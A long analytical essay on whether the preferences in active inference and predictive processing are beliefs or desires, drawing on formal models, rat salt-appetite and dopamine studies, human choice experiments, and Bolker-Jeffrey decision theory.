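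*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021), interprets the translation in terms of codes. An efficient code gives probable outcomes shorter strings than improbable ones, using −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P. In a code designed for the animal's C, food takes 0.15 bits to describe and the absence of food takes 3.3 bits. An agent that maximises expected utility acts as if it were trying to make the world take few bits to describe in this code.

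The average description length is the entropy of what actually happens plus the divergence from C. The certain food takes 0.15 bits on average to describe and the nine-in-ten plan takes 0.47, so minimising description length leads to the certain food, as maximising utility does. The animal came to prefer the gamble because minimising risk alone leaves out the entropy.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* contains a trick for making the entropy the same for every plan. Suppose a roll of dice decides whether the nine-in-ten plan succeeds. We can roll the dice whichever plan the animal chooses, and count the result as part of the outcome without preferring any result to another. Both plans then have equal entropy, and the animal that minimises risk now takes the certain food. Merely adding a detail the animal doesn't care about to our description of the outcome has reversed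 its choice, which is awkward for anyone who wants C to represent what the animal really wants.

The translation proves that any utility function over finitely many outcomes can be written as a probability distribution. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum in the formula can be infinite, as it is when every possible number of paperclips has a utility of 1. In a comment below the post, johnswentworth proposes leaving such distributions unnormalised. But even where the translation works, it doesn't show that a preference is a prediction. If we divide the price of each item in a shop by the total, the results also obey the rules of probability, but they aren't a forecast.

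Readers of the post raised both sides of this issue. AlexMennen noted that the construction makes no reference to the probabilities that the agent uses for its beliefs. Leon Lang suggested that an agent might combine its two aims by starting with the "wrong" prediction that the world is already as it wants, and then changing the world until the prediction is right. Lang wondered whether this was what people meant by predictive processing, and wasn't sure whether to believe it. The formula is compatible with that arrangement, but an agent with a separate goal and an accurate forecast satisfies the formula equally well. (Whether a person's choices fix a unique pair of probabilities and utilities is a further question.)

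### Are the numbers in C beliefs?

In their 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, which Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that using expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences, and that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief." They admit that this looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief apart.

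The hungry animal's probabilities are evidence against this description. The animal goes to the orchard with probability 0.83 and stays in its den with probability 0.17, so its overall chance of food is 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.60. It has all the information used in that calculation, so 0.60 is its best forecast of whether it will eat. C gives food a probability of 0.9. The animal would be contradicting itself if both numbers were predictions of the same event, but not if 0.9 is a target.

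Junker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking how C functions. C serves as a benchmark for choosing plans, and it can stay the same while A and B change. Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to blue but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, the agent learns to expect blue everywhere, but its C doesn't change, so it still prefers red.

Suppose that, after a long search, the agent expects blue with probability 0.99 wherever it goes, while its C gives red a probability of 0.9. Every plan then has a risk of about 2.2, so the agent can do nothing to lower it. A theory with only stubborn predictions had trouble with the widow who wants her husband back. The newer model represents her case easily because it allows what she expects to differ from what her C favors.

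A defender could object that the belief in question is about what the agent will do, not about colours. On this view, the agent believes that it will follow whichever plan has the lowest expected free energy. Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises expected free energy must expect to do so, because otherwise it would infer that it was going to do something else, and would then do that instead.

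The objection is right that the model contains a belief of this kind, and the belief is true, since the agent in the blue world does whatever brings it closest to red. However, the agent works out this belief from A, B and C together. If we change C so that the agent prefers blue, it will expect to act differently even though it has learned nothing new about the world. A belief that depends on a preference in this way can't replace the preference. Sajid and colleagues also concede that their argument doesn't cover how to construct expected free energy, so it can't show that the construction avoids desires.

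Other researchers in the field accept that the model contains desires. According to Junker and colleagues' summary, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue that certain terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role that everyday psychology gives to desires, because they lead the agent to change the world to fit them. Since a "belief" in this literature is only a probability distribution, calling C a prior belief needn't conflict with saying that the agent wants what C describes. This seems the best way to read the formalism, but accepting it means giving up the bolder claim that a science of the mind could do without desires.

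A defender of that claim might appeal to the free energy principle instead. Some writers take the principle to imply a "desert landscape" view of the mind, on which, in Clark's phrase, "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such". Junker and colleagues report that Clark resisted this view while Friston has sometimes endorsed it, and they distinguish two readings of the principle. If it describes the mechanism that keeps creatures alive, and every such mechanism excludes desires, the desert view follows. If it means only that we can describe any lasting system as though it minimised free energy, the mechanism could include anything, including desires. The second reading is safer, because the principle is supposed to apply to both drops of oil and people, which persist in very different ways.

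### A truthful model with a separate goal

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare active inference with control as inference, a reinforcement learning framework that also treats choosing an action as inference. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a variable for whether the agent is acting optimally. The probability that the agent is acting optimally in a given situation is e^r, where r is the reward, which must be zero or less so that e^r does not exceed 1. The agent assumes that it will have acted optimally and infers what it must have done.

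With suitable rewards, the hungry animal's extra variable would be true with probability 0.9 when it has food and 0.1 when it has none. If it goes to the orchard, the probability of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Given that it went and succeeded, the probability that it found food is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. The animal would be wrong to treat this as a forecast, because the true chance of finding food in the orchard is still 0.7. An agent that made this mistake would take reckless gambles, because it would act as if assuming success made success more likely.

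Control as inference avoids the mistake by requiring the agent to use its accurate model when it predicts the results of its actions. To choose an action, the agent can suppose that it succeeded, but it can't change its estimate of how the orchard works. Under this rule, the animal goes to the orchard with probability 0.79 if it would otherwise be equally likely to go or stay. If it could choose between certain food and the nine-in-ten plan, it would favour the certain food, because the rule compares expected rewards and gives no bonus for uncertain outcomes.

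Active inference has no extra variable. According to Millidge and colleagues, it puts the goal into the model of the world by making valued observations more probable than they really are. They say that active inference loses a degree of freedom this way. Its model gives each observation a single probability, which can't represent both what the agent wants to see and what it expects to see, whereas control as inference can represent the two separately.

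They see the contrast as philosophical as well as technical. Control as inference fits the usual view in machine learning, in which an agent should perceive the world accurately and use what it perceives to plan. In active inference, they say, successful action depends on biased perception. But this description fits the older version of the theory better than it fits the model with A, B and C. In the grid-world agents of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, for example, the formula for inferring past and present states contains A and B but no preferences, so the agents can infer where they are without being biased by what they want.

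Active inference still has an advantage over control as inference in exploration. Millidge and colleagues point out that control-as-inference agents explore by acting more randomly, whereas active inference agents look for informative observations. An engineer might reasonably want an agent with both an accurate model and goal-directed curiosity, and the mathematics allows this.

### Separate models for prediction and preference

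The more recent *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, makes the division explicit by defining expected free energy with two distributions. The forecast distribution contains what the agent predicts will happen under a plan, and the target distribution contains what it wants to happen. The paper states that the preferences are not part of the generative model. Some earlier papers used the same symbol for the preferred probability of an observation and for its probability according to the model, which made the two easy to confuse.

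Their analysis of the mathematics shows why the confusion matters. Suppose an animal smells fruit with probability 0.6 when there is food nearby and 0.4 when there isn't, and that its preferred probability of smelling fruit is 0.8. If its preferences must also cover the hidden states and obey A, there are no valid preferred probabilities for those states, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.4 can reach 0.8. Solving the equations gives 2 for food and −1 for no food.

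A limit like this constrains forecasts but not wishes. An animal with such a poor nose cannot expect to smell fruit 80 per cent of the time, but people often want things they believe to be impossible. Champion and colleagues treat the result as a warning to modellers who want to define preferences over both states and observations in the same agent. Modellers can still build a coherent agent by defining preferences over just one of the two.

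They also find that expected free energy has less theoretical support than its wide use suggests. The version that measures risk over observations, as in the food example, yields the form with information gain but still has no rigorous justification. The version that measures risk over hidden states does have a justification, but its derivation assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states at some time in the future, so it can't explain why an agent has goals or why it should achieve them.

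Da Costa and colleagues make the strongest case that beliefs and desires have a common basis. They describe an agent by a prediction model and a preference model, which resemble Humean belief and desire, and derive both from a single probability distribution over everything the agent and its surroundings might do. The prediction model gives the probability of events if the agent takes certain actions, while the preference model gives their probability when its future actions are left open. On this account, saying that a creature prefers warmth means that similar creatures with similar histories usually end up warm.

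If this is right, preferences are a kind of statistical expectation, and the two models differ only in whether they specify what the agent does. But the definition is implausible for creatures that are doing badly. A stray dog that usually ends up cold and hungry would prefer cold and hunger. Da Costa and colleagues also allow modellers to specify the preference model independently of the prediction model, as long as the two agree about what each state looks like. When they build an agent, they do this and choose its preferences themselves.

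Da Costa and colleagues use the example of a maze with two upper arms, one of which pays $1,000 per step while the other costs the same amount. A cue at the bottom reveals which arm pays, and the agent has two moves. They report that an active inference agent goes to the cue first and then collects $1,000 for certain. In their comparison, an agent that maximises expected reward has no preference among the first moves, so it sometimes stays in the middle and learns nothing. They conclude that active inference is sensitive to information and averse to risk in the everyday sense.

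The comparison is unfair to the reward maximiser. If it accounts for what it will learn, it can calculate that fetching the cue is worth $1,000. Trying an arm at random is also worth $1,000 on average, since it yields either $2,000 or nothing over the two moves. Staying put is worth nothing on average, so the maximiser wouldn't stay.

The active inference agent's caution is also hard to explain. Its log-preferences are 1,000 for the good arm, −1,000 for the bad arm and 0 elsewhere, so an even chance of the two arms averages 0, the same as a visit to the cue. The agent is also equally unsure beforehand where the money is, whichever place it visits first. The risk formula therefore gives the same score to going straight to an arm and to visiting the cue. Da Costa and colleagues note that if the bad arm costs $1,001 and standing in the middle costs $1, reward maximisers behave just as their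 active inference agent does. So an observer who sees an agent go to the cue can't tell which mathematics it uses, or whether its designer called the numbers rewards or beliefs.

### Soft and hard preferences

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) tests how much the choice of C matters with everything else held constant. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right in four moves. At first they could tell which square they were on but didn't know what their actions would do. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeeded.

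Some agents had hard preferences, with almost all the probability on one square. Others had soft preferences, with more probability on squares nearer the goal. The experimenters also gave half the agents an intermediate goal for each step, in effect a preferred route, and the rest only the final goal. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without intermediate goals, performance dropped sharply at around the fiftieth episode, after which at least 60 per cent of the agents reached the corner in most episodes. Among these agents, soft preferences worked slightly better than hard ones. Agents without intermediate goals tried more routes, so they learned more about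 how the grid worked than agents with a fixed route.

A preference can therefore influence what an agent comes to believe, because it affects where the agent goes and what evidence it finds. The same is true of people, and it does not undermine the distinction between wanting and believing. The agents revised B after each episode, but their preferences stayed as the experimenters had set them. The paper describes risk as the contrast between "how things are and how they should be" for the agent, and A and B, however accurate they become, represent only how things are.

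## What do experiments on brains and choices show?

The models with tables A, B and C store forecasts and goals separately because their designers set them up that way. Experiments could test whether animals do something similar. The most useful experiment would change what an animal wants without changing what it expects, or the reverse. Experiments on choice can also help, because an agent that matches a preferred distribution will sometimes give up certainty for variety, while an agent that maximises value has no reason to.

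Evidence that wanting and expecting are clearly separate would count most against optimistic predictive processing. Preference predictive processing and reinforcement learning already separate them, so choosing between those two depends more on how people weigh uncertain outcomes.

### A disgusting taste that rats suddenly wanted

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, accompanied by its own sound, always appeared just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, with some pressing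 themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it within a few seconds. They pushed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but treated the other two levers as before. When their sodium levels recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

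The rats had no chance to learn anything new about the lever between the last day of training and the test, so they presumably still expected salt from it. The injections changed their bodies, and this was enough to make them pursue a cue they had avoided.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning can't explain this. It stores one value for each cue, built up from past rewards, so the salt lever should have kept its bad value until the rats tasted salt again and liked it. The result also counts against the rule that taught the agent on the frozen lake to prefer holes. By the day of the injections, the rats had tasted the salt dozens of times and had only come to avoid it.

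Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which an animal recalculates the attraction of a cue each time it meets it. If we leave out any later rewards, the formula is:

attraction of the cue = learned value + ln κ

κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. In the rats' state during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever has its learned value, say −3. If the appetite for salt raises κ to 150, the lever's attraction becomes −3 + 5 = 2. The rats didn't become any keener on the sugar lever, so κ has to be specific to salt. The 2009 paper predicted an instant change of this kind before the experiment, although the researchers already knew that salt-deprived rats would seek out sour or bitter flavours that had once accompanied salt.

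A defender of the reduction can say that the rats stubbornly predict a normal sodium level, that the injections produced an error in that prediction, and that the lever indicated a way to remove it. The theory already includes stubborn predictions about the body. But these rats had never been short of sodium before, so they couldn't have learned that salt would help. The defender has to add an inborn connection between the taste of salt and the body's need for it, and the idea of a stubborn prediction gives no reason to expect one.

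Rival theories need something similar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives a reinforcement learning agent a drive function, which measures how far its body is from a set point. The rats would behave the same whether a theorist called the set point a target or a prediction. Either way, the rat's forecast that salt is coming stays the same, and something else determines whether that forecast attracts or repels the rat, as a Humean would expect.

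The rats may not have wanted salt in every sense. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had to perform an action to get salt. Rats with a new appetite for salt didn't work for it until they had tasted it again, as if they were relying on their memory that it was disgusting. However, a 1968 study found that sodium-depleted rats pressed more on a lever distinctively paired with salt. If a rat can chase a cue for salt without being willing to work for salt, a single fixed prediction of normal sodium is not enough to explain its behaviour. This is less of a problem for reinforcement learning theorists, who already work with several systems for storing value.

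Yon and colleagues point out that some people with an addiction expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases separate wanting something from expecting to enjoy it or benefit from it, but not wanting to do something from expecting to do it. A defender of the view that desires are predictions can say that the addict predicts very firmly that he will take the drug and hardly predicts any pleasure from it. As with the hunger striker, this reply needs a separate measure of how firm the prediction is.

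### Two readings of dopamine

The salt experiments are also relevant to an argument about dopamine, a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release when an animal meets a reward or a cue for one. In reinforcement learning, the usual view is that these neurons signal a reward prediction error:

error = reward now + discounted value of what comes next − value expected

Suppose a light always comes a moment before some juice worth 1. At first the juice is unexpected, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire in a burst. After training, the animal expects the juice as soon as it sees the light. The neurons now fire in a burst when the light appears, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and firing drops below its normal level.

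Active inference instead links dopamine to the precision of plans. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) associate acetylcholine with the precision of the senses, noradrenaline with that of prior beliefs, and dopamine with that of action selection. On this view, the light produces a burst of dopamine because it makes the animal more confident that its current plan will end in juice. If the animal was already sure of the juice, getting it adds no confidence, and not getting it lowers confidence.

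Both views therefore fit the classic pattern, so a different experiment is needed to tell them apart. One approach is to keep the sensation the same and change its value. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) measured the activity of dopamine neurons while rats tasted a salty solution. In rats with normal sodium levels, activity fell below its baseline. In sodium-depleted rats, it rose to peaks even larger than those the researchers had previously seen with sugar.

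The taste of salt is presumably about as reliable a signal whether or not a rat is depleted of sodium, so these neurons can't just be tracking the reliability of sensations. Friston and Parr don't claim that they do. They could say that the taste makes a depleted rat more confident in a plan that ends with normal sodium. But then the reversal comes from the plan's goal, and precision only transmits it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains the same reversal by making the reward for salt depend on the body's need, while a version with a fixed reward for each taste couldn't explain it.

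Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in the brains of 21 other rats. When depleted rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose by more than 450 per cent in the region that contains the dopamine neurons, and by 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Depletion alone had weaker effects in fewer places. The circuit therefore probably takes part in the change, but Fos takes an hour or more to peak, so it can't be used to show whether the neurons fired at the moment the lever appeared. Either view of dopamine would have to explain the neurons' activity at that moment.

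A sharper test would raise dopamine while someone is choosing. If dopamine represents the precision of plans, the person should choose her favourite option more consistently without changing her mind about which option is best. *Prediction in action*, a review of the experimental evidence for active inference, treats a link between random exploration and the precision of beliefs about plans as one of the theory's distinctive predictions. However, many reinforcement learning models have a temperature that controls randomness in the same way, and a theorist could propose that dopamine sets this temperature in a model that still has rewards. So even clear evidence for the precision view wouldn't show that the brain doesn't use values.

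### The dog behind the fence

Predictive processing also uses precision to explain attention, on the view that the brain attends to whichever signals it expects to be most precise. In *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020) criticise this view. They argue from existing findings that people attend to things associated with reward or punishment even when they expect the signals to be imprecise. In their example, a woman walks past a house every day, and one morning a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking and snapping. From then on she looks at the fence whenever she passes, although the dog is rarely there.

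The Doberman doesn't establish this by itself, because a dog can be improbable without being hard to see or hear. A defender can't explain why the woman looks at the fence just by saying that she wants information, because a rare event provides little information on average. If the dog is out one day in 20, a glance at the fence yields 0.20 nats, whereas a glance at a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green yields 0.69. Someone who cared only about information would therefore look at the light.

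The fence becomes the better place to look once we consider how bad each mistake would be. If a bite is 100 times as bad as being surprised by the light, the expected cost is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for ignoring the fence and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for ignoring the light. Ransom and colleagues think predictive processing has trouble with this case because it is meant to work without a cost function. They suggest that Bayesian decision theory, which has one, might explain this kind of attention, though they admit that nobody had yet built the model.

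Defenders had already published three accounts of emotion that might answer the objection. Miller and Clark proposed "embodied inference", Seth explained emotion through predictions about the body's internal state, and Joffily and Coricelli connected it to the rate at which free energy changes. Ransom and colleagues reject all three. Seth's account seems the easiest to apply, since the woman can predict that her heart will race if the dog appears. But if she watches the fence because that upset would be so large, her attention depends on what is at stake rather than on how reliable the signal is.

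Preference predictive processing handles the case better. A woman who looks at the fence can cross the road in time, so a plan that includes looking scores well if her preferences assign bites a very low probability. But this solution relies on the separate store of preferences that optimistic predictive processing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Because precision is flexible, brain recordings are also hard to interpret. A predicted stimulus should produce less error than a surprising one, and so a smaller response. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, discuss responses that are sometimes largest for the stimulus people most expect. Defenders can reply that people were attending to the expected stimulus, which raised the precision of its error signals and so amplified them. That may be true, but the theory then allows either result unless the experimenter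 controls attention independently.

### Choosing between snacks

The most direct test of matching against maximising comes from a group that included Friston. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 students to go without food for at least three and a half hours and then choose between snack lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely to be the prize. The researchers used only the six snacks in the middle of each student's ranking of 18, so that nobody loved or hated any of them. Each student made 300 choices and received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

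In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar average values but different numbers of snacks. Someone who maximised expected value would choose almost at random in these trials, while someone who matched a preferred distribution would favour the lottery with more snacks because its outcome has more entropy. The entropy is 1.39 nats for four equally likely snacks and zero for a single snack.

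Most students behaved as the matching theory predicted. In a statistical model that also included average value and risk, 14 of the 20 had a significant preference for more snacks. Students made the choice predicted by the matching theory in 75 per cent of the trials where the two theories clearly differed. The researchers made this prediction beforehand and designed the experiment to test it, so the result supports the theory more than a known finding explained afterwards would.

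The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Three students significantly preferred fewer snacks, which a rule that always rewards entropy can't produce. The researchers also fitted both theories to each student's choices and scored the fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Scores closer to zero are better, and matching scored −4,680 against −4,957 for value maximisation. Matching also fitted better for 15 of the 20 students. But one student accounted for 182 points of the 276-point lead, though the researchers' main comparison used a method that limits the influence of such outliers. The lead also depended on allowing precision to vary between people. When the researchers gave everyone the same precision, the theories almost tied, at −5,171 for matching and −5,167 for value maximisation.

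The experiment doesn't show why people preferred lotteries with more snacks. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open, but the students didn't get to pick a snack from the winning lottery, because it was drawn at random. They may have enjoyed the suspense, or just liked the fuller picture on the screen. In a second experiment, 19 students chose between sets of colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their set. They also preferred sets with more colours, which shows that the preference doesn't depend on food, but they may still have just liked fuller pictures. A better control would show four snacks in both lotteries and make one snack almost certain in one lottery, so that entropy would differ while the number of snacks stayed the same.

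Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility theorist could explain their results by adding a bonus for entropy, but they argue that this bonus would be ad hoc, whereas surprise minimisation requires it. This reasonably supports matching as a theory of choice. It is weak evidence that desires are predictions, because the winning model included a separate set of preferences for each student, which correlated at 0.90 with how much the student said they liked the snacks. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) draws a similarly modest conclusion from the experiment, that surprise minimisation extends utility maximisation rather than opposing it.

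### Apples in the forest

A more recent experiment tests the part of active inference that concerns curiosity. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people while they gathered imaginary apples, which they could exchange for money. A safe path always yielded six apples. A risky path yielded between none and 12, and was randomly in a good or bad state on each of the 120 trials. Participants could give a forest ranger one apple to find out which state the risky path was in.

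Active inference fitted people's choices better than two reinforcement learning models did, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because it captures people's tendency to explore. People usually paid the ranger an apple to learn which state the risky path was in, but they didn't need to be curious to do so, because a reward maximiser who had learned the average yields would also pay. The risky path yielded 9.6 apples on average in its good state and 2.4 in its bad one, while the other path averaged 6. Someone who asked and then took the better path would average (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples, compared with 6 for someone who never asked.

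The comparison used basic reinforcement learning models, whose adjustable parameters were a learning rate, a temperature and, in one model, a prior. The active inference model had separate adjustable weights for reward and for each of two kinds of information. Its success is evidence that people value information. But the comparison did not include a reinforcement learner with a bonus for information, and active inference with adjustable weights looks very much like that learner.

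One result fits poorly with the snack experiment. When people didn't know the state of the risky path, both paths had an average of six apples, but the risky one had far more entropy (about 1.5 nats, against none for the safe path). If people value apples in proportion to their number, the matching rule that Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested predicts that they will prefer the risky path. But Zhang and colleagues found that people chose the two paths about equally often. A defender of the rule could say that people dislike the chance of getting nothing, and that this dislike happened to cancel out the attraction of variety. This is possible, but it explains the result after the fact, and testing it would require a separate measure of how much people dislike that chance.

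The scalp recordings linked expected free energy to activity towards the front of the brain, and different kinds of uncertainty to different but overlapping regions. Expected free energy includes expected reward, so a region that tracks how good a plan is might show a similar link whichever theory is correct.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* (2025) discusses a reanalysis of the two-step task, which researchers commonly use to separate planning from habit. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg found that active inference models explained some existing data sets better, but the ranking of the models changed for data collected online and for data from an experiment with electric shocks. A general theory of choice shouldn't need a different form for each setting, though people may plan less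 carefully at home than in a laboratory.

### What would tell the theories apart

At least some of the models can be told apart. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* (2026) simulated agents that used Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, and then tried to explain their choices with several active inference models. None fitted well, so these versions of active inference can't imitate every behaviour. But this doesn't show that a reinforcement learner with suitable bonuses would be equally bad at imitating active inference, which is the comparison that matters for the snacks and the apples.

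The evidence is therefore strongest against the simplest theories. The salt experiment counts against the theory that animals store one fixed value per cue, and against the theory that their wants copy their expectations. The snack experiment counts against the theory that people care only about average value when they choose. The evidence does not rule out preference predictive processing or a reinforcement learner that responds to its body and seeks information. These two will be hard to tell apart as long as researchers fit the weight on uncertainty to each person. Researchers could make progress by estimating that weight in one task and using it, unchanged, to predict the same person's choices in another.

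Optimistic predictive processing can still explain the rats and the woman at the fence, but it is weakened by having to give some predictions a role that ordinary predictions don't have. *Prediction in action* treats reliance on optimistically biased beliefs as a prediction unique to active inference, and calls the support for the framework as a whole "fragmentary", since most studies weren't designed to distinguish it from its competitors. Finding that thirsty people overestimate their chances of a drink wouldn't be enough to favour the theory over a Humean one, because a Humean can say that the desire caused the optimism.

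A better experiment would change the prediction first, by leading some thirsty people to expect a drink and others to expect none. Researchers could then offer both groups a guaranteed drink and ask what they would pay for it. Since the drink is now certain, a difference in price can't come from different beliefs about whether it will arrive. If desires are firm predictions, the people who had expected a drink should pay more. A Humean could still answer that people hate to lose something they were counting on, so the researchers would also need to find out whether the earlier expectation had made the drink more attractive or its absence more painful.

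## Is the line between probability and utility fixed by what a person prefers?

Most choices, unlike deciding what to pay for a guaranteed drink, depend on both how likely an outcome is and how much someone wants it. A ticket with a 0.5 chance of a prize worth 2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and so does a ticket with a 0.25 chance of a prize worth 4. If we know only that someone values her ticket at 1, we can't tell what probability she gives to winning or how much she values the prize.

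The same goes for the man who distrusts his tap. Drinking from it was worth 0 to him when he thought the chance of illness was one in ten and valued illness at −90. It would also be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 if he thought the chance was one in five and valued illness at −40, and he would still walk to the shop. This follows from the formula for expected utility, however his brain works.

An observer could learn more by offering him other choices. Decision theorists have worked out how much someone's complete preferences would reveal, and the answer depends on which options the person can compare.

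### Events as arrows

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank events, such as "I go for a swim with friends". *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) sets out two theorems about this theory. One gives conditions under which a person's preferences fit some probability and value for each event. The other specifies how many different sets of these probabilities and values fit the same preferences.

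As in Lewis's proof, the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could come about. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) uses the swim to explain why this average always depends on beliefs. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. Bolker's version assumes that every event divides further in this way, so no event has a value independent of belief.

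Some economists want governments to respect what people want without adopting their mistaken beliefs, by considering only preferences about final outcomes. Broome objects that if the value of even "a swim with friends" depends partly on beliefs, there may be no final outcomes to consider. Broome thinks this objection is strong but not conclusive, because a complete description of a possible world might count as a final outcome.

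The mathematics is easier to follow with one extra quantity. Let P be the probability of an event, V its value, and Q = P × V. If A and B can't both happen, then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Multiplying the second equation by P(A or B) gives Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B), so Q adds just as P does. We can therefore draw each event as an arrow that goes P units across and Q units up, and combine two events that exclude each other by putting their arrows end to end. The value V = Q/P is the arrow's slope, so the person prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope.

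If we rotate the whole drawing slightly, the steeper of any two arrows is still the steeper, so the preferences are the same. But each arrow now has a different P and Q. More generally, we can replace the old numbers as follows:

new P = cQ + dP

new Q = aQ + bP

The change preserves the preferences if *ad* − *bc* is greater than zero and the new P is positive for every possible event. We also choose the scale so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the second line by the first gives new V = (aV + b)/(cV + d). The slope of this function is (*ad* − *bc*)/(cV + d)², which is always positive, so events stay in the same order of value. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, no other changes preserve the preferences.

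When *c* is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the values change only in their zero point and unit, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other *c* also changes the probabilities, which are the agent's forecasts. Active inference, by contrast, turns a utility function into preferred probabilities without changing the agent's forecasts.

### Two paths and two worlds

A traveller has to choose between a left path and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city worth 1, and the right path leads to bandit country worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5, and the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5. She doesn't know which world she is in or which path she will take, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25.

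A 30-degree rotation makes new P = 0.866P − 0.5Q and new Q = 0.866Q + 0.5P. For the left path in Left World, Q is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Its new P is therefore 0.217 − 0.125 = 0.092, its new Q is 0.217 + 0.125 = 0.342, and its new value is 3.73. The new probabilities of the four combinations add up to 0.866, so the table shows them divided by that total. Dividing the Qs by the same number leaves the values unchanged.

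| Event | P | V | Rotated P | Rotated V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| **Goes left** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| **Goes right** | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

She prefers to go left with both sets of numbers. With the original numbers, her choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. With the rotated numbers, if she goes left, she is 75 per cent likely to be in Right World (0.32/0.43), and if she goes right, she is 69 per cent likely to be in Left World. The rotated numbers describe a pessimist who expects whichever path she takes to be the wrong one, but cares so much about the city that she goes left anyway.

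Rotating the drawing 30 degrees the other way produces an optimist. If she goes left, she thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that she is in Left World, and she values the city at only 0.27. The realist, the pessimist and the optimist rank every event in the same order. The optimist is a little like the creature in optimistic predictive processing, which expects things to turn out well. But an observer who knew only her preferences could equally well describe her as a realist with stronger desires.

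The preferences do fix some things about her beliefs. A rotation multiplies the probability of each event by a factor that depends only on the event's value, so two events of equal value keep their relative probabilities. Left World and Right World both have an average value of 0, so each still has a probability of 0.5 after the rotation. Broome describes how preferences could reveal the relative probabilities of equally valued events. Suppose someone likes A and B equally, and likes C more. If A and B are equally probable, she will be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". If A is less probable than B, she will prefer "A or C", because C makes up more of it than of "B or C".

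### When the probabilities are unique

We can rotate the drawing only so far, because probabilities must stay positive. In the first rotation, the new probability of an event is proportional to its old probability times (0.866 − 0.5V), which is positive only if V is below 1.73. If the city were worth 2 instead of 1, its new P would be 0.25 × (0.866 − 1) = −0.03, so we would have to rotate the drawing less.

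If the values of events are unbounded both above and below, any *c* other than zero makes some probability negative. The probabilities are then unique, and only the zero and the unit of utility remain free. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* expresses this geometrically. Every mixture of P and Q is a candidate for the new probability, and the candidates that are positive for all events form a set of either one or two dimensions. If the set has one dimension, rescaling any candidate gives back the original P, but if it has two, the rotations become possible.

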